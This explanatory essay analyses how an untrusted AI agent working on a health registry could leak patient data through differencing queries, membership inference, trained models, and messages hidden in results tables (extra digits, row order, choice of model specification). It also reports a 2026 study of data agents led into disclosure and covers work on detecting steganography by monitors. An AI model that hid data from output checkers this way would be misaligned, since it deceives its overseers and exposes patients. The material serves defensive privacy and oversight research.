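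In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) treated 34 of the 180 published sets of tables as a system of equations and looked for individual records that would produce the published counts. Each record had a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of the populated blocks, an attacker can verify from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record is correct, with ages grouped into 38 bands. These blocks contain 97 million people, only about 31% of the population, because small blocks are easier to solve.

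A rebuilt record has no name, so an attacker has to match it with an outside list of names, addresses, ages and sexes to identify someone. Abowd and colleagues focused on 3.4 million people in the solved blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block. An attacker could infer these people's race and ethnicity answers with 95% accuracy.

The Census Bureau's earlier claims were broader and caused a long dispute. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) describes a worst case in which an attacker has a list of names and addresses as good as the Bureau's own. That attacker would make 238 million matches. Roughly 180 million of them, or 58% of the population, would be correct. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

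Critics disputed this figure on two grounds. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each attaches different identities to the records. If so, a match based on one of them would prove little. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that chance explained much of the success. As *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* recounts, they simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics and found it roughly as effective as the Bureau's. The *Note* adds its own comparison using real 2010 census data. It calls this a "simple inference non-attack" because the method draws only the kind of statistical inference that a census is supposed to allow.

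The chance objection is serious for the 58% figure. If 95 of a block's 100 residents are white, guessing "white" for everyone is right 95% of the time and reveals no secret. But the objection doesn't apply to the 3.4 million people in the later study, because the most common answer in their block is wrong for them. Muralidhar's objection doesn't apply to the solved blocks either, because only one set of records fits the tables at that level of age detail. It still applies to many of the other 212 million people.

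The census reconstruction is weaker evidence about a service with a minimum count of 10, because the census block tables had no minimum. They broke down age and sex by race, so a reader could sometimes find the only resident of a given age and sex on a block and learn that person's race. A minimum count would have removed many of the numbers that made the reconstruction so precise, but some danger would have remained because Dinur and Nissim's attack works with large groups.

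### Checking each request against all earlier answers

Query auditing is the obvious way to guard against combined answers revealing private facts. Before the data holder answers a request, software checks what the new answer would reveal when combined with all the earlier ones.

For exact totals, the auditor uses linear algebra to check whether the answers reveal a single patient's value. Each answered request becomes a row with one column per patient, containing 1 if the patient belongs to the group and 0 if not. If adding and subtracting multiples of the rows can produce a row with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the same operations on the answers give that patient's value. At clinic 9, subtracting the row for 211 patients from the row for 212 produces such a row, so the auditor would have answered the first request and refused the second.

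This limits how much the registry can ever publish about one variable. Ten thousand independent totals determine all 10,000 values, so the auditor must stop releasing new ones before it reaches that number. Once it stops, it can give only answers that the questioner could already calculate.

For yes-or-no facts, even that limit is too high, because the linear algebra doesn't use the fact that each value must be 0 or 1. An answer of 0 for a group of 50 patients reveals all 50 outcomes. Bernt Lindström's solution in the 1960s to a puzzle about finding counterfeit coins with few weighings implies that about 2,000 well-chosen exact counts determine 10,000 yes-or-no values. Auditing is much harder when it takes the 0-or-1 restriction into account. Deciding whether a set of counts fixes anyone's yes-or-no value is coNP-hard in general, so every known method becomes impractically slow on some inputs.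 With amounts of money or days in hospital, the data holder may want to stop a reader from narrowing a value down to a small range as well as from learning it exactly. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes the time and memory that existing auditors need for this as excessive when users can request arbitrary aggregates.

A refusal can also reveal private facts. Suppose an agent has already obtained the total time ten patients spent in hospital, 50 days, and now requests the longest stay in the group. If the longest stay was 5 days, all ten must have stayed exactly 5 days, so an auditor that checks the true answer before deciding will refuse. It will answer if the longest stay was more than 5 days, because that answer doesn't reveal how long any particular patient stayed. An agent with access to the auditor's rule can therefore infer from the refusal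 that all ten stayed 5 days.

Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim solved this problem in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Their auditor decides whether to answer using only the earlier requests, the earlier answers and the new request, without looking at the new request's true answer. The questioner has the same information and could run the same calculation, so she learns nothing new from a refusal. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this as a simulator that could reproduce the decision without access to the database.

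This approach leads to more refusals, because the auditor has to refuse if any answer that is still possible would reveal somebody's private information. In the example, it would always refuse to reveal the longest stay, even if the true figure was a harmless 19 days. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead proposes that the auditor calculate everything a refusal reveals and take this into account when judging later requests. The auditor can then look at the data, but it has to solve a series of optimisation problems to decide what to release.

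All these methods work only if the data holder knows exactly what each answer means. That is easy to determine for a sum over a stated group, but very hard for a regression, a survival curve or a chart produced by several hundred lines of code. In practice, to audit an agent's requests, the data holder would have to restrict the agent to a short list of calculations and run them with the data holder's own software.

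### Follow-up questions and pooled answers

An agent that sees each answer before it asks the next question can leak more with fewer requests. Suppose the data holder rounds every count to the nearest 5. The agent starts with a group that shows 30 readmissions and adds other patients one by one, asking again each time. When the figure jumps to 35, the true count has gone from 32 to 33. The agent takes out the last patient it added, which brings the true count back to 32. It can now test any other patient with one question, by adding her to the group. The figure rises to 35 if she was readmitted and stays at 30 if she wasn't.

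An auditor could stop this by refusing requests for groups that differ by one person. But it has to judge each request without knowing which ones will follow. A harmless answer may make a later, more useful request unsafe, so what the registry can publish depends on the order of the requests. A hostile agent could deliberately use up the safe answers, leaving none for honest researchers. Forbidding follow-up questions would block the rounding trick but not reconstruction, because Dinur and Nissim's questioner can choose all the random groups in advance.

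Pooling answers across users is harder to stop. One agent requests the clinic 9 table with 212 patients, and another, working for a different user, requests the one with 211. An auditor that keeps a separate history for each user will approve both. The agents don't need to be in contact, since anyone can subtract one table from the other if both appear in journals.

The data holder therefore needs one history of answers for the whole dataset, as if all the users were a single person. Honest researchers will then get refusals because of tables they have never seen. This also weakens the argument for simulatable auditing, because that argument depends on the questioner knowing all the earlier answers. If she doesn't, she can learn something about other people's results from a refusal. Publishing the whole history would restore the guarantee, but researchers may not want to reveal unfinished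 work. Even a complete history does not include tables from another organisation that holds records on the same patients.

### What happened when researchers tried it on data agents

*Data Agents Under Attack*, a study from June 2026, tested whether systems that answer questions about databases can be led into this kind of disclosure. In one example, which uses the same trick as clinic 9, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax.

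The researchers tested four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. They defined 14 attack methods and wrote 25 test inputs for each, 350 in total, by applying five templates to five business databases. The BigQuery agent received only 275 because it couldn't run three of the methods. The researchers also ran all 350 inputs on DB-GPT with three other language models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

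Two of the 14 methods use composition, which means combining the answers to several questions. In one, the user asks a series of permitted questions and does the combining. In the other, the user gives the agent a single goal, and the agent plans the questions and combines the answers itself.

| System | User asks the questions | Agent plans the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
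| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |

Each percentage for a single system is based on 25 attempts, so the difference between 0% and 4% for Databricks is one success. The researchers counted any effect that the rules forbade as a success, so an attempt could succeed without recovering a complete record.

The success rate depended heavily on the language model. On DB-GPT, the user's own series of questions succeeded in 44% of attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2, 32% with Gemini 3 Flash, 28% with GPT-5.2 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agent planned the questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 40% and the other three reached only 4% to 8%.

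These rates measure how the agents behaved, so a low rate doesn't mean the combined answers were safe. DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, which protected the data by accident. Databricks blocked most attempts to make it break its rules, and its agent often cited the policy it had to follow. That is more encouraging, but the protection depends on the agent applying the policy.

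In the study, the adversary is a user or someone who supplies data, and the agent is supposed to enforce the rules. In the registry, the agent may be the adversary, and a policy in its instructions would not stop it. The successes with agent-planned questions are still relevant because they show that some agents could carry out a reconstruction after a single request. The researchers recommend controls that track everything an agent has released over a whole session. If an agent can return a month later under another user's account, the data holder would have to track its releases for as long as the dataset is in use.

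## Working out who is in the data

Subtraction and reconstruction recover what a record contains. Published results can also reveal that a particular person's record is in the data. Finding this out is called membership inference, or tracing by some computer scientists. The person doing it already knows something about the target, such as her blood results or DNA, and wants to find out whether she belongs to the group behind the published numbers.

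### When membership is the secret

Comparing the two tables from clinic 9 revealed that the woman admitted on 3 March went back to hospital. Membership inference reveals only that she is in a group, so the harm depends on the group. If the group is the whole registry, a reader learns that she was a patient at one of 40 clinics. But if the data holder approves a second study that covers only the registry's 1,000 HIV-positive patients, anyone who can show that she is in that study learns her diagnosis. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, give drug trials and the patient records of an abortion clinic as other cases in which membership matters.

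A correct general finding can also reveal something about a person. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows a smoker can infer that the smoker has a higher risk. Dwork and colleagues don't count this as a breach of privacy, because people would have learned the same thing even if the smoker's record had not been in the study. Membership inference is a breach by this standard, since it works only if the person's record was used.

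### Adding up many small differences

Suppose the registry also holds genetic data, and the HIV study publishes the group's average for each of m genetic markers. Nearly all of these markers are unrelated to HIV, so the group's averages for them differ from the population's only by chance. Each member's data shifts every average very slightly towards her own value. One average reveals almost nothing about her, but the small shifts across many markers can together reveal whether she was in the group.

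The test has four steps:

1. For each marker, subtract the population average from the woman's value and divide by the population's standard deviation, which measures how much people typically differ from the average. Call the result y.
2. Do the same with the group's average. Call the result g.
3. Multiply y by g.
4. Add up the products for all m markers.

If the woman is not in the group, y and g are unrelated, and the sum is zero on average. The average of n people has a variance of 1/n on this scale, so each product also has a variance of 1/n. If the markers are independent, the sum has a variance of m/n and a standard deviation of √(m/n).

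If she is in the group, her own value makes up 1/n of each group average. Each product then includes y²/n, which is 1/n on average, so the sum is m/n on average. Its standard deviation stays about the same. The distance between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

(m/n) ÷ √(m/n) = √(m/n)

With n = 1,000, this gives:

| Number of statistics (m) | Average score, non-members | Average score, members | Standard deviation | Distance | Errors with a cut-off halfway |
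|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | About 1 in 3.5 million |

A distance of one standard deviation is weak evidence about any one person, but it can still do harm. Suppose someone tests all 10,000 registry patients and sets the cut-off so that only 5% of non-members exceed it. The test will flag about 260 of the 1,000 HIV-positive patients and 450 of the other 9,000. A flagged patient then has a 37% chance of being HIV-positive, compared with 10% before the test. At a distance of ten standard deviations, the test would make practically no mistakes.

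The formula describes an average member, and unusual people are easier to detect. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, proved that a person's exposure depends on how far her values are from the population averages. For example, if 1% of people carry a marker, a carrier is about ten standard deviations from the average, and that marker adds as much to her expected score as 99 ordinary ones. A minimum count of 10 helps a little, because it removes markers much rarer than 1% from a table about 1,000 people.

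Noise reduces the distance, but an attacker can compensate by using more statistics. If each published average has a random error of ρ standard deviations, the number of statistics needed rises from about n to about n + n²ρ². *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) credits this result to Dwork and others. Suppose half the population carries each marker, and the data holder adds errors of about five percentage points to every published figure. Then ρ is 0.1, and the distance with 100,000 statistics falls from ten to three. Rounding the counts to the nearest 5 instead would leave it at almost ten.

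### The pooled DNA experiment

Work in genetics made this test a practical concern. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) looked for a way to tell, for forensic purposes, whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample that contains DNA from many people. They used chips that measure about 500,000 SNPs, places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. For each SNP, they calculated whether the suspect was closer to the mixture or to a reference population, and combined the results.

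The team made mixtures from the DNA of people whose genomes were known. In the most dilute ones, 41 or 47 people together supplied 5% of the DNA, or about 0.1% each, and 184 others supplied the rest. The test identified everyone in the mixtures of more than 40 people, with no false positives. It separated the two groups equally well with only 50,000 SNPs. In mixtures of two people, it also flagged the contributors' close relatives, so someone could use a parent's DNA to look for a child.

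A large genetic study publishes the same kind of statistic about its patients, namely how common each version of each SNP is. Homer and colleagues therefore warned that publishing only summaries does not hide who took part.

On 25 August 2008, four days before the article was published, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed the summary files of individual studies from the public parts of its databases, according to an NIH fact sheet (2008). Researchers could still apply for access. NIH acknowledged in *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) that people outside research were unlikely to obtain anyone's detailed genetic data at that time, but it wanted to act before the technology spread. The Wellcome Trust and the Broad Institute also withdrew data. One of Homer's co-authors thought the risk sounded "kind of farfetched", according to The Scientist's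 *NIH reins in genome access*.

A year later, Visscher and Hill (2009) showed in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* that the test's power depends on m/n, the ratio of independent SNPs to people in the group. To catch 80% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, an attacker needs about six independent SNPs per person. Catching 99% while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a million takes about 50. Because neighbouring SNPs tend to occur together, the whole genome provides only about 50,000 independent ones, half the larger number in the table above. That is enough to meet the stricter standard for a group of 1,000 people and the weaker one for a group of about 8,000.

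Visscher and Hill also found a serious fault in Homer's statistic. In one of their simulations, where the group had 1,000 people and the population averages came from a reference sample of only 100, the statistic wrongly placed more than 99% of outsiders in the group. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, also found that the statistic was hard to calibrate and produced too many false positives in practice. But published averages can still reveal who is in a group, because Visscher and Hill's own method caught 69% of members in the same simulation and wrongly flagged only 6.5% of outsiders.

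NIH reversed most of its restrictions on 1 November 2018, according to the University of Miami's *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy* (2018). Two NIH officials wrote in the agency's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* that they knew of no case of anyone matching a person to a study this way, except in research meant to show it was possible. NIH kept extra protection for studies with particular risks, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. This would probably cover the registry's HIV study. NIH has since asked for comments on further revisions to its genomic data policy, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers.

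Ten years without a known case is some evidence that few people have both the means and a reason to do this. It is not strong evidence, though, because someone who runs the test on published figures leaves no trace.

### How much the attacker needs to know

A common objection to membership tests is that they assume the attacker knows more than is realistic. She needs the target's value for every statistic, as well as the population averages. If the statistics are correlated, she may also need to know how they vary together.

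The population averages are usually the easiest part to obtain. Studies of HIV-positive patients often publish figures for a comparison group, and the files that NIH withdrew listed cases and controls separately. Dwork and colleagues also describe a version of the test that needs only one other person's record for comparison, if there are around n² or more statistics.

The correlations are a more serious obstacle. Haghifam and colleagues proved that an attacker who doesn't know them may need about n + n²ρ² reference records to do as well as one who knows the whole population. For a group of 1,000 and errors of 0.1 standard deviations, that is roughly 11,000 people, far more than the study covered. This supports the objection, but it also means that privacy audits based on simulated attacks could underestimate what a well-informed attacker would achieve. Existing attacks use only about as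 many reference records as there are people in the group, and they can't take advantage of more. The proof is about averages of bell-shaped data, so the size of this gap for real models is still unknown.

The target's own values are the hardest to get. A stranger rarely has 50,000 of a patient's genetic markers. But a relative, an insurer, an employer's clinic or a testing company might have some of her data, and an untrusted agent could be working for any of them. The agent has an advantage over the attackers in the genetic studies, because it can choose statistics that suit what its user already knows.

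Suppose the user has the results of 50 blood tests for one patient. A program that publishes the correlation between every pair of tests releases 1,225 numbers. Each correlation is essentially an average of products, so the user can calculate the patient's product for each pair from those results. For a group of 200 patients, the formula gives a distance of about 2.5 standard deviations. Real blood results depend on one another, which would lower the figure, but a table of correlations is an ordinary thing for a researcher to request.

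### Why reading the program doesn't settle the question

The program for the HIV study can be a short loop that calculates the average of each column in a list, and it is the same whether the list has 50 columns or 5,000. Every average covers 1,000 people, so a minimum count of 10 has no effect on most of them. Dividing statistics into "safe" and "unsafe" doesn't help either, because the division is based on the form of each number and not on how many there are.

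File limits are also too high to prevent this. OpenSAFELY allows 5,000 rows in a table. If each row held one independent average for the same 1,000 patients, the distance would be √5, or about 2.2 standard deviations. Someone who accepted wrongly flagging 5% of non-members would then identify about 72% of members.

A reviewer can at least count the statistics and the patients. The data holder could, for example, set its software to block the release of more than 250 averages about any group of 1,000. This would limit the distance for a typical member to half a standard deviation, and an attacker would catch about 13% of members at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the limit would have to cover all users together, since four users who combined 250 averages each could reach a full standard deviation. Unusual patients would still be more exposed than the formula suggests.

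The reviewer can't check what the recipient knows. A table that is nearly harmless when its reader has only a patient's name reveals her diagnosis to a reader who has her genome. The code doesn't show which kind of reader will receive the table, and the data holder can't control who reads it after publication.

### Trained models as outputs

Released output contains many more figures when it is a trained model, a program that has learned from the records how to make predictions. For example, the registry's agent might offer the clinics a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Ritchie and colleagues write that a very large statistical model might have a hundred or more coefficients, while machine-learning models can have millions of parameters. A trained model also usually comes as a binary file, which a person can't read.

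Some models contain patient records by design. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction for a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to keep that data. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, keeps the records that fix the boundary's position. Ritchie and colleagues print the contents of a saved file for a very simple model trained on four observations, and the file contains all four. An honest researcher could release such a file without realising that it contains anyone's data.

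Other models store records less directly, through overfitting. A model with many parameters can fit the peculiarities of individual patients as well as the general pattern. It then tends to make more accurate or confident predictions for patients it was trained on than for new ones, and an attacker can use this difference to infer whether someone was in the training data. People with unusual characteristics are again the easiest targets, because the model may have adjusted some of its parameters to fit them. An attacker can also try model inversion, which means searching for the training data that would have produced the model.

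In 2017, Shokri and colleagues demonstrated membership inference on neural networks that an attacker could only query. The usual method is to train several imitation models, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so she can learn how a model's answers differ between those records and ones it hasn't seen. By 2020, researchers were using such attacks to audit privacy. Haghifam and colleagues (2025) found that the attacks in use still work in much the same way, using the reference data mainly to set the cut-off between members and non-members.

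For some simple models, an attacker can directly calculate the best possible test of whether someone is in the data. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) does this for Bayesian networks, which use tables of probabilities to describe how variables depend on each other. The trade-off between false alarms and correct detections follows from the network's structure and the number of records, so a data holder could estimate the danger before releasing the network. Nobody has an equally simple formula for large neural networks, so data holders have to test them to estimate the danger.

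### Attacking the model before its release

GRAIMatter, a British project on releasing models from trusted research environments, found that people can't tell by looking at a model whether it reveals personal data. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) advises data holders to withhold some records from the researchers. The data holder can then run the finished model on both the training records and the withheld ones, and check whether an attack can use the model's answers to tell the two sets apart. According to DARE UK, the project also published a first set of programs for simulating attacks.

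SACRO-ML is the current toolkit for this work. The *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) recommends it and similar tools when data holders can estimate a model's risk only by simulating attacks on it. The guide suggests that the results can help demonstrate that nobody's data is identifiable. That is rather optimistic, since a different attack might succeed where the simulated ones failed.

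The data holder can also miss a privacy leak by looking only at an attack's average accuracy. Suppose an attack recognises 20 of 10,000 training patients with certainty and guesses about the rest. It will be correct for about 50.1% of all 10,000, which looks like guessing even though 20 people have lost their privacy. For this reason, Azize and Basu recommend measuring the risk to each person separately. As with ACRO's checks, the data holder has to run the attacks itself.

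*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) places this testing in a wider procedure for research environments. The RELEASE-AI framework has six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 practical statements sets out something that a particular person, such as the researcher or the operator of the environment, must, should or could do. The measures include simulated attacks, differential privacy (which limits how much any one record can affect the result), licences, and secure query systems that let users send questions to a model without receiving the file. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data could be.

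The related 2025 guide groups models by the kind of output they produce. If a model stores records, for example, the data holder can anonymise the training data or keep the model behind a query system for trusted users. The query system prevents users from reading the records directly from the model file, but they can still attempt membership inference from the answers. Limiting the number of queries makes this harder.

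RELEASE-AI should work well for a known research team whose main risk is carelessness. With an untrusted agent, the data holder has little basis for judging an attack unlikely, because the agent that built the model may be the attacker. The data holder would be prudent to put every such model in the tier for likely attacks. Tests for overfitting also might not detect information the agent put in the parameters on purpose.

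The simplest rule is UK LLC's, which bans AI models from leaving its environment. Researchers can still use AI methods inside it, with approval. UK LLC cites concerns among participants and the public about data security, disclosure, and unfair or biased results. Other environments prefer to judge each model individually. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson describe a method for assessing a model's risk before release in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*. They developed it through workshops with researchers, data owners and the public.

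Under a ban, doctors couldn't use a readmission model for warnings about their patients, because it couldn't leave the registry's environment. The ban still seems the better default for models written by untrusted agents, because nobody then has to work out what a file with millions of parameters contains. It doesn't apply to the HIV study's averages, which could leave the same environment in an ordinary table.

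## Messages hidden in ordinary results

A table can also carry private facts unrelated to its subject. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not notice the message. In the registry, the table of 80 readmission rates could contain the hidden message, and the observer is the output checker.

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, but it doesn't conceal that the message exists. If a readmission table arrived with a block of encrypted text at the bottom, the checker would refuse to release it because the text was unreadable. A sender who wants both protections can encrypt a message and then hide it.

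A hidden message in a table depends on a prior agreement about what some detail means, so a reader who doesn't know the agreement sees only an ordinary table. In accidental disclosure, the sensitive information is openly visible, as when a table shows a rate of 100% for a clinic's only older patient.

### The confinement problem and the prisoners' problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program somebody else owns. The program might do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. Wrong results are evidence of bad work, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

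Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data. A trusted research environment already blocks most of them, such as storing the data until the program's owner next uses it, writing to a file that the owner can open, or sending a message to another program. Two others are harder to block. The program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program on the same machine can observe the slowdowns. It can also encode data in the bill for its services, because its owner must get a copy. The registry's table resembles the bill, since the program is run to produce a table for release. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reducing it to zero would take much more.

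Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for paths that nobody intended to carry information, such as the slowdowns. He called the bill a legitimate channel, and by his definition information hidden in a table also leaks through a legitimate channel.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into the channel. The program's owner publishes the pricing rules, and the customer or a trusted intermediary works out the bill. In the registry, the data holder would calculate the 80 rates itself from a written definition. That is practical for a readmission table, but a data holder that could write every analysis itself wouldn't need an agent. Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

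Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read everything in them. They agree, but look for a way to hide a second message inside the innocent one, which Simmons called a subliminal channel. In the registry, the program corresponds to one prisoner, the table's intended reader to the other, and the data holder to the warden.

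The prisoners can send a second message because they are allowed to authenticate their letters. Each letter includes extra bits that let the recipient check that it is genuine. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that the prisoners can use some of these bits to carry a hidden message without changing the visible one. If they use 8 of 20 authentication bits this way, a forger's chance of passing the check rises from about one in a million to one in 4,096. Under conditions that Simmons considered quite reasonable, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

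### How much a table can hold

A table usually has details that its readers don't need, and these can carry a hidden message. An output's capacity is the number of bits it could carry besides its stated content. If the output could equally well have taken N acceptable forms, the choice among them can carry log₂ N bits. Two forms give one bit, which is enough to reveal one patient's HIV status, and 1,024 forms give ten bits.

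Clinic 17 had 121 patients under 65, of whom 23 went back to hospital. The table could give this rate as 19.0%, which is precise enough for any reader, or as 19.0083%. The three extra digits have 1,000 possible values. In 80 cells, they have 1,000⁸⁰ or 10²⁴⁰ possible combinations, and

log₂ 10²⁴⁰ = 240 × 3.322 ≈ 797 bits

A table carrying 797 bits could encode the HIV status of 797 patients at one bit each. If only 10% of patients are positive, the list compresses well enough for 797 bits to cover about 1,700 patients, and six such tables could cover the whole registry.

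The number of acceptable forms depends on what the checker can verify. With 121 patients, a rate has to be a multiple of 1/121, so 19.0083% is possible but 19.0517% isn't. A simple tool that has the patient numbers could reject most arbitrary digits. However, researchers often publish rates that a statistical model has adjusted for differences in age or illness, and these needn't be simple fractions. The tool would also accept a count that is wrong by one patient. If every cell could show either of two neighbouring counts without anyone noticing, the table could still hide 80 bits.

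Rounding to one decimal place removes the three extra digits and everything in them, provided that the data holder's system does it after the agent's program has finished. But the program may have other free choices:

| What the program can choose | Acceptable forms | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Three unneeded digits in each of 80 cells | 10²⁴⁰ | 797 bits |
| The order in which the 40 clinics appear | 40! | 159 bits |
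| The starting number for a random procedure, out of a million | 10⁶ | 20 bits |
| One of 16 model specifications | 16 | 4 bits |
| Whether the run ends with a table or an error message | 2 | 1 bit |

The data holder can sort the clinics and set the starting number itself, but the model specification is harder to control. Suppose a study of readmission leaves four decisions open: whether to enter age as a number or in bands, whether to count planned readmissions, whether to keep patients who died within 30 days, and whether to drop or estimate missing values. A statistician could defend any of the 2⁴ = 16 resulting specifications. If the program's choice depends on the records, that choice can carry four bits, such as the HIV status of four patients. Rounding the coefficients doesn't prevent this, because the reader only needs to know which specification the program used, and any proper report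 of the results states that.

A choice that depends on the data doesn't look suspicious either. As Ritchie and colleagues note, researchers may produce a very large number of models while exploring different specifications. The data holder could remove the four bits by requiring each submission to fix its specification in advance, but the program then couldn't adapt to surprises in the real records, such as a variable that is missing for most patients.

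Four hidden bits are too few to copy a registry, but one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a person the recipient already has in mind, and 14 bits are enough to single out one of 10,000 patients. An agent that submits 50 analyses and can hide four bits in each can send 200 bits.

### What a test of the output can find

Hidden messages sometimes leave statistical traces. Suppose a program writes the HIV status of 80 patients directly into the last digits of a results table, using odd digits for positive and even digits for negative. If about 8 patients are positive, only about 8 of the 80 digits will be odd, compared with about 40 in a table with no hidden message, and anyone who counts them will notice. But if the program encrypts the list first, the bits will look random and about 40 digits will be odd, so the count won't reveal the message.

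Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave this difference a precise definition. The warden sees an output x and has to decide between two explanations. Either x is innocent and comes from the distribution P_C, or it contains a message and comes from the distribution P_S. Cachin measures how far apart the two are by their relative entropy:

D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

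The sum runs over all possible outputs. D is zero if the distributions are identical and positive if they differ. For the unencrypted list, an honest digit is odd half the time and a digit with a message is odd a tenth of the time, so each digit contributes

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.74

and the whole table has a D of about 59. For the encrypted list, D is zero if honest last digits are odd exactly half the time and independent of one another.

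D limits how well any test can perform. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the hidden messages. With D = 0.1, he misses at least 93% of them. With D = 59, that minimum is practically zero, and counting odd digits would catch almost every message.

Cachin calls a system perfectly secure if D is zero, which means that outputs with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. The warden can then do no better than guess without looking at the output, even with a cleverer test or a more capable AI reviewer.

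If D is small but positive, the warden's chances improve with the number of outputs. For a fixed rate of false accusations, the share of senders that the best test misses falls roughly as 2⁻ⁿᴰ over n independent outputs. With D = 0.1, the test would miss about one sender in a thousand after a hundred tables. The sender can respond by hiding less in each table. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies this trade-off to AI agents that coordinate secretly. Ghanem predicts that below some rate of hidden bits, detection from behaviour alone is no better than chance, but nobody has yet measured that rate for real agents. Ghanem also warns that current methods largely miss a message spread over several sessions, which in the registry would mean several submissions.

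Cachin cautions that his definition is only as good as the model of innocent outputs. It makes an encrypted letter perfectly secure if innocent letters consist of random bits, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange such letters. Nobody knows the exact distribution of honest readmission tables either. That includes the agent, which can't be sure of imitating real tables perfectly if it has seen only dummy records. But Cachin also constructed a scheme that doesn't require knowing the distribution, provided that innocent messages consist of independent repetitions of the same experiment.

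A sender can avoid the problem if innocent senders already choose at random. In one of Cachin's examples, Alice normally sends an image chosen at random from a set that look identical to the human eye. When she has a message, its encrypted bits determine which image she sends, and the choice looks exactly like an innocent one. An agent could hide a message in its choice among the 16 specifications in the same way if honest agents chose evenly among them. If nearly all honest agents followed one convention, an agent that kept departing from it would stand out.

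Cachin's result applies to a warden who has only the output and a general idea of what innocent outputs look like. A data holder that recalculates the table from the real records with its own program has a single correct table and will find any altered digit. This works well for the 80 readmission rates, because their definition allows only one correct value for each. It doesn't reveal a message hidden in the choice of specification, because every number is correct and recalculating the chosen model would give the same coefficients.

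### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a test that doesn't require the distribution of innocent messages. A hidden message is useful to somebody who can decode it and less useful to everybody else, so they measure that difference. The receiver is a model that may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. Both attempt the same task, once with the message and once without it:

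- I_rec = the receiver's score with the message − its score without it
- I_sen = the sentinel's score with the message − its score without it
- steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen
- normalised gap = (I_rec − I_sen) / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Each score is the best the model can achieve. A normalised gap of 0 means the message helps both equally, and a gap of 1 means it helps only the receiver.

The experiments used reasoning traces, the working notes that a language model writes before it answers, so the same model was both sender and receiver. Because Anwar and colleagues thought current models had only a rudimentary ability to hide messages, they either enciphered the notes themselves or trained models to use codes.

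In one experiment, a model learned to keep track of a coin by writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. These notes raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points from the same notes, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. With a sentinel that had learned none of the codewords, the gap was 0.92. In another experiment, the gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the researchers enciphered a larger share of the words. The gap shrank when the sentinel was allowed to reason for longer, because the sentinel worked out the codewords more often.

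The gap depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. A smaller sentinel sometimes benefited more from lightly enciphered notes than the receiver did, because it was worse at the task without them, and the gap became negative. A positive gap can also arise without any deliberate message, because the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. To tell these cases apart, Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels of different ability.

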